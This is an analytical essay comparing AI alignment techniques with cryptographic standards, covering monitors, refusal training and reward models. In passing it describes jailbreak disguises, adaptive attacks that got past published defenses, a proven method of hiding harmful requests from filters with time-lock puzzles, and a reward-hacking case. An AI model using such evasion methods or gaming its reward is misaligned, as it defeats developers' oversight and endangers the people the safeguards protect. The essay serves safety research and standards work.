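# Could Alignment Techniques Be Standardized and Deprecated Like Cryptographic Algorithms?

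## Cryptographic algorithms, alignment techniques and the proposal to treat them alike

Cryptography protects information from people who want to read, alter or forge it. Cryptographers choose a small number of basic algorithms in public, let anyone attack them, and write the ones that hold up into standards. When an algorithm weakens, they publish the date by which users must stop relying on it. AI alignment is the work of making AI models behave as their developers intend. Its techniques are widely used, but there is no comparable process for standardizing or retiring them. Each company largely picks its own methods and replaces them when it sees fit.

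### Primitives, protocols and libraries

A primitive is a basic cryptographic algorithm that does one narrow job. A cipher such as AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, takes a secret key and a block of data and returns a scrambled block that only a holder of the key can unscramble. A hash function such as SHA-256 reduces a file of any length to a 256-bit fingerprint, and nobody should be able to find two files with the same fingerprint. A signature scheme lets the holder of a private key sign a document so that anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A primitive's specification is exact, so two programmers who implement AES separately must get identical output from the same key and block.

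A protocol is an exchange of messages that uses primitives for a larger purpose. TLS, which secures web traffic, uses signatures to verify a site's identity, a key-exchange method to agree on a fresh secret, and a cipher to encrypt everything after that. It can fail even if every modern primitive in it is sound, for instance if an attacker tricks both sides into falling back on an old, weak cipher. A software library, such as OpenSSL, is the code that implements primitives and protocols. A bug in the library that leaks the key from memory is not evidence that the cipher is weak.

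Several bodies set cryptographic standards, and the most influential is NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its standards bind US federal agencies, and firms elsewhere tend to follow them, partly because governments are large customers. NIST also runs a validation program in which accredited laboratories test whether products implement the algorithms correctly. It has chosen several of its algorithms through multi-round competitions. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, cite these competitions as an example of seeking outside scrutiny, since every candidate must come with a fully public description. NIST also seeks scrutiny after choosing algorithms. When NIST (2023) released draft standards for three of the four it had picked the year before to withstand quantum computers, it asked cryptographers worldwide what needed changing.

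The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes international standards that national bodies vote on. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers, writes the internet's protocols and so decides which cryptographic primitives TLS may use. Neither can force anyone to comply. On the web, browser makers do much of the enforcement. If Chrome or Safari stops accepting certificates signed with a certain algorithm, visitors to any site that still uses such a certificate see a warning page, and the site's owner has to switch or lose visitors.

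### Reward models, monitors and refusal training

A reward model scores another model's outputs. To build one, developers show people (or an AI model working from written principles) two answers to the same prompt and record which they prefer. They then train the reward model to give the preferred answer the higher score. In the usual formulation, if the two scores differ by d, the reward model's predicted probability that a judge prefers the higher-scoring answer is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The developers then train the main model to produce answers that score well, often with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. In a 2025 post, Anthropic described using a similar mixture of human preferences, model-generated preferences and rewards for good outcomes to turn a raw model into a helpful and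 harmless one. A reward model should guarantee that the judges would prefer a higher-scoring answer to a lower-scoring one. This has to hold even for answers the main model finds during training, which may look nothing like those the judges compared.

A monitor is a classifier or model that reads another model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or internal activity and flags or blocks what it judges harmful. Typically it produces a score, and the developer sets a threshold above which the system blocks the message or calls in a human. Some monitors read very little, such as the one in *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which sits between the user and the model and uses only the text of the prompt. According to *DecipherGuard* (2025), an ideal input monitor would block every jailbreak (a prompt crafted to get around a model's safeguards) and let every safe prompt through. Lowering the threshold catches more jailbreaks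 but also blocks more safe prompts. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) adds lost performance and extra computation to the list of side effects, and found that papers introducing such defenses usually measured only some of them. It also notes that designers of these defenses commonly assume the defender already has a labeled collection of safe and adversarial prompts to train on.

Refusal training changes the model itself. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals and train the model on the pairs. They also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, so that the model keeps answering those. The technique should guarantee that the model declines a forbidden request however the user words it, and still helps with everything else. In a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher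 Nicholas Carlini pointed out that GPT-4 would refuse a plain question about ending humanity but answer the same question when it was disguised. In one popular disguise, the user reminisced about a mother who read out napalm recipes at bedtime. Carlini argued that developers need a model to stay aligned even on the worst inputs, whereas one like this only looks aligned on ordinary ones.

### Earlier comparisons with security and cryptography

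The comparison between AI safety and security has its source in *The Security Mindset* (2008), in which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier described a habit of looking at any system and asking how someone could make it fail. One example was SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier's first idea was to paint it on someone else's valuables and call the police.

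Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took up the term for AI. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a page on a now-defunct reference site that Yudkowsky and others had written by 2017, reuses the SmartWater story and adds cryptographers' standard advice, "don't roll your own crypto". Programmers who ignore it tend to reinvent the same bad cipher, which combines the data with a short secret string repeated over and over. It is very fast, but anyone with training can crack it. The page argues that people do not search hard for holes in their own designs and so should submit safety schemes to outside experts, though it allows that some discoveries about building advanced AI should stay private. Unlike the attackers every cipher faces, an AI that its makers built correctly is not an enemy. The page still recommends scrutinizing it as if it were one, because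 a powerful optimizer searching for whatever scores best will run into the same flaws an attacker would look for.

Yudkowsky went further in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue. An ordinarily paranoid programmer hides the password file, or encrypts it and hides the key. A programmer with the deeper skill stores only a one-way hash of each password, so that security no longer depends on keeping the file secret. The dialogue also warns against applying twenty clever amateur codes in sequence and trusting that they cannot all be weak, because an intern at the National Security Agency could break the result in an afternoon. The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, contrasts building a simple internet service, where developers can look up the usual precautions and assemble software that others have already checked, with building a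 very new kind of system, where they must invent the best practices first. Standard alignment techniques would bring AI developers closer to the position of those building a simple internet service.

In an early exchange, *control and security*, the writer Wei Dai hoped that the likeness would not be so close that controlling AI literally required robustness to adversarial inputs. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that it depends on the adversary, and said he would settle for resisting adversaries no smarter than the best AI that available computing power could produce. Security practitioners have mostly been more pessimistic. In *Security Mindset* (2022), a practitioner of some twenty years who writes as elspood recommended bug bounties for AI safety and guessed that very few substantial programs could get through a year of million-dollar bounties without a payout.

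Wei Dai later applied "don't roll your own" outside cryptography. *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025) opens with a story from Dai's internship in a software company's cryptography department. A colleague from another department insisted on using a homemade random-number generator until Dai, who had no experience attacking them, quickly broke it. The colleague then switched to an established algorithm. Dai would like disputes in alignment and other fields that rely on philosophy to end the same way, but thinks they rarely can, because these fields have few "clean attacks" that settle a dispute and no accepted standard library to fall back on. A commenter objected that the advice is right for engineers but wrong for researchers, who would stop inventing. Dai's footnote had already addressed this by saying that people can invent freely but should not deploy an invention in anything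 important until extensive review has produced a consensus that it is likely to be secure.

Researchers in adversarial machine learning, who study inputs crafted to make models fail, borrowed Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy steals the system, as long as the key stays secret. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) presented an image-classification defense with a public algorithm and a secret key. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) examined classic security design principles, including open design, to find what machine learning would need before it could offer guarantees like those of cryptography. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues applied Kerckhoffs's principle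 to testing, saying that evaluators should assume the attacker knows everything about the defense. The defender may hold back a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system.

The rule has not become universal. Seven years later, *AlcaTRAz* openly states that it does not claim robustness against an attacker who knows its defensive rule, and that its experiments test only attackers unaware of the defense.

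Some of the same researchers have asked how mature their field is compared with cryptography. David Evans, a computer scientist, devoted a 2018 keynote, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, to forgotten lessons from information security. In *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, Carlini (2021) repeated Evans's observation that cryptographers aim to limit an attack's chance of success to 2^-128 and consider a scheme broken at 2^-127, while the corresponding figures for machine learning are one half and one. Carlini asked whether the field was where cryptography had been in the 1990s, and suggested it was at an even earlier stage, before Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s gave cryptography its mathematical foundation.

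Hall and colleagues come closest to discussing the institutions. They argue that AI developers should learn from how security researchers state what a system does not protect against, reward people who find flaws and agree on how to disclose them. But they are writing about transparency, and they do not suggest standardizing reward models or setting retirement dates for them.

### The proposal as an argument

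Nobody appears to have worked out a full proposal for standardizing and retiring alignment techniques. The pieces above supply a mindset, a warning against homemade designs and a rule about secrecy. None lays down who would choose the techniques, what exactly a standard would contain, or how a technique would lose its approval. In its strongest form the missing proposal would go something like this:

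1. People can define a break so that everyone agrees when one has happened.
2. The thing standardized stays the same from one use to the next.
3. Open selection and public attack give justified confidence.
4. Sound parts stay sound when non-experts combine them, code them and use them.
5. Users can move off a broken technique in time, and there is something for them to move to.

Therefore an institution could standardize and deprecate alignment techniques much as NIST and its counterparts do with cryptographic algorithms.

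The first premise is modeled on cryptographic attacks whose success is indisputable. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) observes that the tasks of cryptanalysis, such as recovering a key or forging a message, have exact objectives, and that anyone can check a result by running it. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), for example, AI models attacked primitives drawn mainly from four NIST competitions, and two of the models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, independently found a way to recover the full secret key of SpoC, an encryption scheme. For refusal training, the premise needs a similarly settled answer to whether the model should have withheld a given reply.

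The second premise is easy to overlook because cryptographers rarely have to state it. AES is the same function in a phone as in a bank, so a successful attack on one, or years of failed attacks, is evidence about both. A standard for monitors would need to specify something equally fixed for the evidence to apply to. Under the third premise, confidence comes from many capable people trying and failing to break an algorithm or technique, though their failure doesn't prove that the next attempt will fail. Public attack can provide this confidence only if the attackers are skilled, have a reason to try and know what they are attacking.

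Under the fourth premise, a developer with no training in alignment could install an approved monitor next to an approved refusal method and get at least the protection each gave alone. Cryptographers face the same demand whenever a primitive goes into a protocol and then into a library for ordinary programmers. The fifth premise is about retiring a technique. In standards, users may still run a deprecated algorithm at their own risk until it is withdrawn, but they may no longer use a disallowed one to protect anything new. Both labels assume that someone can find the systems that use the old algorithm, that their owners can replace it without rebuilding everything around it, and that a better one is ready.

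## What counts as breaking an alignment technique

Cryptographers usually agree on whether someone has broken an encryption scheme, because they write down beforehand what an attacker may do and what counts as winning. They write this security definition as a game between the attacker and a challenger who holds the secret key. To reach the same agreement about alignment techniques, researchers would have to write comparable games for monitors, refusal training and reward models.

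### The chosen-plaintext game

The usual game for encryption is indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack (IND-CPA), a descendant of a definition that Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed in 1982. Garg (2026), in *Private-Key Cryptography*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. The challenger generates a secret key and flips a coin, b, which comes up 0 or 1.
2. The attacker asks for encryptions of any messages at all, then hands over two messages of equal length, m0 and m1.
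3. The challenger encrypts m0 if b is 0 and m1 if b is 1, and returns the result.
4. The attacker may ask for more encryptions, including encryptions of m0 and m1.
5. The attacker guesses b and wins if the guess is right.

Anyone can win half the time by guessing at random, so the attacker's advantage is the distance from one half:

advantage = |Pr[attacker wins] − 1/2|

A scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of the key length grows. For practical use, O'Neill's *Foundations of Applied Cryptography* measures the attacker's resources directly, as running time and the number of messages encrypted. Every attacker with realistic resources must then have only a small advantage.

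The attacker only has to tell two messages apart, not recover a message or the key, so a scheme that survives the game hides everything about a message except its length. Any scheme that always encrypts the same message the same way fails, because the attacker can ask for the encryption of m0 in step 4 and compare. In O'Neill's example, the message is an order to fire or not to fire a missile, and an eavesdropper who has learned what the encrypted "fire" looks like will recognize it every time. Applying AES to each block of a message separately fails in the same way, even though nothing is wrong with AES itself.

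Whether a scheme counts as broken also depends on when the attacker chooses the messages. In a weaker version of the game, the attacker sees only one ciphertext and has to pick m0 and m1 before the challenger generates the key. Garg describes a scheme that can pass the weaker game but fails the full one. Its key includes an extra random string, x. The scheme encrypts x as plain x and attaches x to the end of every other message's ciphertext. In the full game, the attacker asks for any encryption, reads x off the end, submits x as one of the two messages and can tell which one was encrypted. An attacker who had to choose the messages in advance would almost never pick x.

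Many tests of AI defenses resemble the weaker game because evaluators try a fixed list of old jailbreaks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 defenses by adapting their attacks to each one. The original reports for most of these defenses gave near-zero attack success rates.

### Security levels and kinds of failure

The security level is the amount of work the best known attack needs. At 128 bits that is about 2^128 steps, which would take roughly 10^19 years at a trillion steps a second. The claim for AES with a 128-bit key is that no attack is faster than trying the keys one by one. RSA, an older public-key method, has always had attacks much faster than trying every key, so cryptographers choose a key long enough to compensate for the best known one. For a 128-bit security level, an RSA key needs about 3,072 bits.

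In cryptography, an attack that takes less work than a cipher's claimed security level is a break, even if it is impractical. Schneier, in *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*, gives the example of a cipher whose keys take 2^128 encryptions to search and an attack that takes 2^110. Nobody could carry out that attack, and some published breaks also need absurd amounts of data or storage. Schneier still counts them as breaks because they are evidence "that the cipher does not perform as advertised".

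This strictness avoids arguments about what a spy agency can afford, because it only requires checking that 110 is less than 128. It also gives early warning. Schneier notes that most breaks start against a version of the cipher with fewer rounds (repeated scrambling steps), and that cryptanalysts eventually extend them to the full cipher, sometimes years later.

Under a literal reading of the rule, AES-128 is broken. The best attack on the full version dates from 2011 and takes about 2^126 steps, slightly fewer than a search of all the keys, plus 2^88 blocks of data. Hardly anyone treats this as a reason to stop using AES. Cryptographers can disagree about whether to call AES-128 "broken" without much trouble because they agree on how many steps the attack takes.

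*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), an article on a consultant's blog, distinguishes three kinds of failure:

- **A coding bug.** The algorithm is sound and the software gets it wrong, so a patch is enough. An Anthropic model found bugs of this kind in the OpenSSL and wolfSSL libraries in April 2026.
- **A design weaker than claimed.** Every correct implementation has the weakness, so the designers must change the parameters or the algorithm. The article puts the July 2026 attack on HAWK, a candidate signature scheme, in this group, along with an improved attack on AES cut from ten rounds to seven, which leaves the full cipher safe.
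- **A full practical break.** Someone defeats the complete scheme at its intended settings, as happened in 2022 to SIKE, a candidate in NIST's competition for quantum-resistant algorithms.

Alignment techniques have coding bugs too, and a jailbreak that gets dangerous instructions out of a deployed model is a practical break. But they mostly lack the kind of break in between, where a design is shown to be weaker than claimed. Showing that requires a numerical claim about the design's strength, and the numbers reported for monitors and refusal training are mostly success rates on a particular test set. So experts seldom learn that a technique is weakening while its users are still safe.

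### Monitors

A monitor fits the form of a game fairly well. The developer fixes the monitor and its threshold and shows that it flags no more than, say, 1% of a stated sample of ordinary traffic. Without that condition, a monitor that flagged everything would be unbeatable. The attacker gets a stated number of attempts and kind of access. Nasr and colleagues use three kinds: full knowledge of the model's parameters, access to its output probabilities, and access to its final output only. The attacker wins by getting a harmful message past the monitor.

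Suppose a monitor has an independent 99% chance of catching each harmful attempt. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 0.99996, and 69 attempts are enough for a better than even chance. The attacker needs 100 attempts on average, so the monitor's security level is a little under seven bits. By comparison, someone guessing a 128-bit key has only a 2^-68 chance of having found it after 2^60 guesses, which is more than a billion billion.

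The example also shows that "attack success rate" is ambiguous. The attacker succeeds on 1% of attempts but, with 1,000 attempts allowed per test case, on more than 99.99% of test cases. A standard would have to specify which rate it uses and how many attempts it allows.

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula implies, and one who resubmits the same blocked message may never get through. The developer can also close an account after a few flagged messages, whereas nobody can stop a person from guessing keys on their own computer. Banks limit guesses in the same way. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities, about 13 bits, but the cash machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses. If the developer allowed three attempts per account, the attacker facing the 99% monitor would have about a 3% chance of success per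 account and would need 34 accounts on average, which is a real obstacle for a casual attacker but a minor one for a criminal group.

A much better monitor would have a failure rate that is hard to measure. To keep the attacker's chance over 1,000 attempts below one in a million, the monitor could miss only about one attempt in a billion. A developer who wanted 95% confidence in that figure from testing alone would need about three billion attempts without a miss. Cryptographers get a probability of 2^-128 by counting the possible keys instead of testing, but nobody knows what the equivalent count would be for a monitor.

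### Refusal training

The obvious game for refusal training starts from a list of forbidden outputs. The attacker may word a request in any way and wins if the model produces something on the list. Whether an attack counts as a break therefore depends on the list, and people disagree about which borderline outputs belong on it.

One prompt that worked in the tests by Nasr and colleagues asked for material for a spy thriller in which a disillusioned scientist lists ways to make "disruptive materials" from readily available resources. Nearly everyone would call it a break if the model replied with a usable recipe, but many people would not if it replied with a few chapter headings from a chemistry textbook. Replies that a determined reader could complete with an afternoon in a library fall in between. The encryption game has no such middle ground, because the attacker wins by guessing a single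 bit consistently better than chance.

Nasr and colleagues found no common procedure for evaluating the defenses they studied. They mostly followed each defense's original test, added some standard benchmarks, and warned that the results are not necessarily comparable across defenses. They also checked every successful attack by hand to rule out any that merely exploited a flaw in the automatic scoring, so whether a defense counted as broken depended partly on the checkers' judgment. By contrast, *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* gives two different 638-bit messages that have the same fingerprint under a reduced version of Keccak, the function behind SHA-3, and any reader with a computer can confirm the match in milliseconds.

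Developers can define a break more clearly by narrowing the list of forbidden results. One defense that Nasr and colleagues attacked, StruQ, came with a test of whether hidden instructions could make a model print a fixed phrase. Success on that test is as easy to check as a hash collision, but printing a particular phrase matters little. It is more useful to forbid an action. If planted text gets an AI agent to invite a stranger to a company's chat channel, anyone with access to the channel's member list can check whether the attack worked. For agents with a clear list of forbidden actions, the premise that everyone can agree on a break seems about right. For advice on chemistry, self-harm or election campaigns, a standards body could appoint judges and accept their verdicts. This would produce final decisions, but people who already disagreed about borderline cases would still disagree.

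### Reward models

For a reward model, the attacker is the training process. It searches for answers that score well, and in effect it breaks the reward model if the score rises while the people whose judgment the score is meant to capture like the answers less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, define over-optimization in nearly the same way, as the range in which increasing the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward.

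*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first careful measurements of overoptimization. Because people's judgments are expensive to collect, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of the labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using reinforcement learning and, separately, best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

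Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimized model's distribution of answers has moved from the original's. The gold score R, measured from its starting point, then followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α governs the early gains, β governs how quickly things go wrong, and both depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at α/β, beyond which people (or here, the gold model) would prefer the model as it was before anyone optimized it. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The proxy score goes on rising past both peaks. Gao and colleagues had settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tried n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so training could go further before the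 true score fell.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) later found the same rise and fall in methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these results, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for that exact formula.

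Aouad and colleagues then worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with spread σ, and that whoever picks the pairs for comparison knows nothing about those rewards. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence and p the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt, then no policy can beat the original by more than

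σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the best gain grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, though plain log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxies. Once data is the limiting factor, doubling the gain takes roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons, so a developer with 1,000 would need about a trillion. In cryptography, by contrast, moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit AES key squares the work of a key search and adds only about 40% to the user's computation.

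The KL budget doesn't work as a reward model's security level. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, and they point out that a tiny, well-aimed change could alter a model's behavior substantially within a small budget. They also expected their curves not to cover cases in which a capable model deliberately manipulates the reward model, and warned that the curves might not hold there. A security definition has to cover attackers who look for such cases. The bound by Aouad and colleagues covers every policy within the budget, but it limits only how much good the optimization can do, not how much harm.

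Requiring no gap at all is also unrealistic. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Skalse and co-authors that, except in trivial cases, an "unhackable" proxy, one that nobody can over-optimize, must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. Cryptographers faced a similar problem. Perfect secrecy requires a key as long as the message, so they settled for secrecy against attackers with limited resources. A workable definition for reward models would likewise have to limit the optimizer, with a limit that small, well-aimed changes could not evade.

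It would also need a stand-in for "what people want". Gao and colleagues could draw their curves only because another model supplied the true score. They say their setup's main limitation is that it leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what those people intend. An earlier experiment by other researchers showed such a gap when a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as though it were grasping a ball.

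### Secret keys and missing proofs

One objection to the whole exercise is that alignment has no secret key. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher should stay secure even if everything except its key is public. Because the key is random, its length determines how many guesses an attacker needs to find it. A model's parameters can't serve as the key because they are not random, they are expensive to replace, and many developers publish them. It is therefore unclear what a definition should let a defender keep secret.

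Hash functions suggest that a secret key isn't essential. An attacker knows every detail of SHA-256 and succeeds by finding two inputs with the same fingerprint. Such pairs exist, since there are infinitely many inputs and only 2^256 fingerprints, but the claim is that finding one takes about 2^128 steps. Refusal training could aim for a similar claim, which would admit that jailbreaks exist and state how much work it takes to find one. At present nobody can state an amount that would impress a cryptographer. Nasr and colleagues argue that nobody should consider a defense secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in 24 hours, however much those hours cost.

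Another reply on behalf of alignment is that cryptography has no proofs either. This is half true. O'Neill presents a theorem about counter mode, a way of using a block cipher such as AES to encrypt long messages. If the attacker sees N encrypted blocks of n bits each, then

advantage ≤ 2 × (advantage in telling the cipher from a random function) + N²/2^n

O'Neill's advantage runs from 0 to 1, twice the range of Garg's. For AES, n is 128, so after 2^40 blocks, or about 18 terabytes, the last term is only 2^-48. Nobody has proved that the other term is small, but cryptographers believe it is because many people have tried for decades to tell AES apart from a random function and failed.

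The theorem is still useful because it reduces the doubt about a complicated scheme to one exact claim about one heavily studied cipher. Alignment researchers have no comparable reduction showing that getting a forbidden answer out of a model would require solving a well-known hard problem. But agreement about breaks doesn't depend on proofs. Nobody had proved that the hash function MD5 resisted collisions, yet it was clear that MD5 was broken when Xiaoyun Wang and co-authors published collisions for it.

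### Certified robustness

Some defenses do come with theorems. Researchers call a classifier certifiably robust at a given input if they can prove that no change within a stated limit will alter its answer. Randomized smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight guarantee in 2019, adds random noise to an input many times and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s, and the winning answer comes up with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then no change of total size below

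s × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and size means ordinary Euclidean distance. The theorem assumes nothing about how the classifier works and covers every attack within the limit, including ones that nobody has invented yet. (In practice p comes from sampling, so the certificate carries a small, chosen chance of error.)

With s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the limit is about 1.16. In a grayscale image whose pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, the certificate covers changing one pixel from black to white, but not two. It guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can be certified too.

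Erase-and-check, a 2023 method for language models, applies a similar idea to text. To guard against added endings, a safety filter checks the prompt and every version of it with up to d tokens (word fragments) cut from the end. If the filter would flag a harmful prompt on its own, the method will also flag that prompt with any ending of up to d tokens, because one of the shortened versions is the original. The guarantee assumes that the filter recognizes the plain request, and it gives no protection against someone who rewords it. These certificates are as exact as a security definition, but attackers have no reason to stay within the limits they set.

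### Limits on filtering

In the other direction, Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models no efficient filter can work. Their main theorem concerns filters that read prompts. It assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, that there are many different innocent prompts, and that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve. In their version, the solver must square a number t times in succession, modulo the product of two large primes, while the maker, who knows the primes, can take a shortcut.

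The construction exploits the random numbers that a language model uses to choose its next word. An attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key, so that the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. The attacker then uses those bits as the random numbers for generating an ordinary-looking prompt. The target model recovers the bits from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without the time to solve the puzzle cannot tell such a prompt from a harmless one. The theorem describes a distinguishing game with the usual roles reversed, in which the filter is the codebreaker and cryptography protects the jailbreak.

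Ball and colleagues also prove versions for stronger filters. If the model and the malicious user share a secret key, or if the model has a public key, standard cryptographic assumptions are enough to prove that every filter that runs in polynomial time (the usual mathematical standard for an efficient algorithm) can be defeated. They use watermarks that survive rewriting to prove a related result for filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

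All of these theorems prove that a model exists which no such filter can protect, but not that the models people use are like that. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may behave in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses tend to become real. They cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people had dismissed as an edge case until a thief used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. That is a fair warning to anyone who wants a filter guaranteed to work with every possible model. It is weaker support for their broader conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, because a developer needs a filter for one particular model and can look inside that model.

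Their theorem on filters that read outputs holds even for a filter with more computing power than the model. They assume a harmfulness oracle, a function that gives the true level of harm of every output. Neither the model nor the filter can consult it when the model is in use. For the proof, they choose an oracle that rates an output as harmful if it hides a suitable puzzle. To define a break of a monitor or of refusal training, a standards body would need an oracle for actual harm, and would have to get people to accept the oracle's answers.

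## What a standard would fix: a recipe, a trained model or a test

After settling what counts as a break, a standards body would still have to decide what to approve. The AES standard specifies a mathematical function, which is the same in every product. Alignment techniques are rarely this fixed. Developers retrain models, fine-tune them, compress them to run on cheaper hardware and rewrite the instructions they are given, and any of these changes can alter how a model behaves.

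### How NIST validates a product that uses AES

FIPS 197, the US standard for AES, includes worked examples called test vectors, which can show that a product is not computing AES. In one example, encrypting the hexadecimal block 00112233445566778899aabbccddeeff with the key 000102030405060708090a0b0c0d0e0f must produce 69c4e0d86a7b0430d8cdb78070b4c55a.

NIST's algorithm validation program turns this into a formal test. The product processes official test vectors, and the program compares its answers with the correct ones. SafeLogic, which sells validated cryptographic software, points out that the vectors include edge cases, where subtle bugs tend to occur. The vectors still cover only a tiny fraction of the 2^256 combinations of a 128-bit key and a 128-bit block. That is normally enough, because the code applies the same few operations to every input, and a mistake in one of them usually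 corrupts nearly every output. Each test is also narrow. The test for HMAC, a way of authenticating messages with a hash function, assumes the hash function works, so the hash function must be tested first.

According to *Cryptographic Testing*, a guide to services from the accredited laboratory atsec, an algorithm must be validated before the module that contains it can be. A module is a chip, device or software library. The standard for modules, FIPS 140-3, covers matters such as how a module stores and erases keys, tests itself and resists tampering. It has four levels, and SafeLogic notes that the cryptography is equally strong at all of them. A Level 4 module is much harder to tamper with than a Level 1 module. *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025) lists a further prerequisite, a separate validation of the source of randomness.

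Neither step tests whether AES is secure. The evidence for its security is 25 years of failed attacks, and validation lets a buyer apply that evidence to a particular product. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, a guide for federal agencies, treats data protected by an unvalidated module as unprotected plaintext. A validated module stays on the active list for five years. Validation is slow, though. NIST reported a significant backlog in 2020, and Lawlor put the program's staff at about 15 people. An equivalent program for AI would have to keep up with companies that release new models every few months.

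### A training recipe

An alignment standard could fix a recipe, which would specify the training data, the kind of base model, the training objective and settings such as the number of passes through the data. A buyer who saw a certificate of compliance would know that the developer had followed the recipe, but not how the resulting model behaves.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on how well recipes for reward models carry over from one base model to another. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas the reward model must give the highest score to the one correct answer out of four, so guessing earns 25%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues also trained reward models from several base models, using two collections of preference data. Combining the collections gave a better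 average score than either one alone, whichever base model they started from, which is the kind of regularity a standard recipe needs.

Other results depended on the base model. In mathematics, it mattered far more than the data, and reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct beat others built on Llama-based models ten times the size. Two models with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama base but different later training also produced reward models with different strengths. Even the usual practice of making one pass through the data to avoid overfitting turned out to be doubtful, since eight of the 18 best combinations of base model and data used two passes.

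A reward model's benchmark score is useful only if it predicts how well the model performs in use. Benchmark scores do predict performance in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had a language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, and had each of 113 reward models pick one. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average result of its picks was 0.87.

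For reinforcement learning, the score predicted much less. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 different reward models and measured it on nine tasks, on which it had averaged 54.1 before the training. Reward models that shared the language model's lineage and had trained on similar prompts raised the average to about 60, whether they had scored 49.8 or 68.5 on the benchmark. Results were significantly worse with reward models from another lineage, including some of the benchmark's top scorers. Malik and colleagues saw the same pattern with other benchmarks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had earlier found that, among the leading reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench tended to go with worse results from training.

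Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to run the recipe of a top-scoring reward model on their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model. This favors standardizing recipes, but a developer who reruns a recipe makes a new reward model, which the original's tests did not cover. The reinforcement-learning experiments also used only one small language model, so the size of the lineage effect in the largest systems is uncertain.

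### A trained model

A standard could instead name one exact set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An open-weight safety classifier, such as one of Meta's Llama Guard models, is about as close as alignment gets to AES. Anyone can hash the file to confirm it is the approved version. A list of prompts with their expected scores would work much like NIST's test vectors, with some allowance for rounding on different hardware. If the certificate included error rates on a stated sample of traffic, a buyer would know that those rates were measured on the same classifier the buyer was running.

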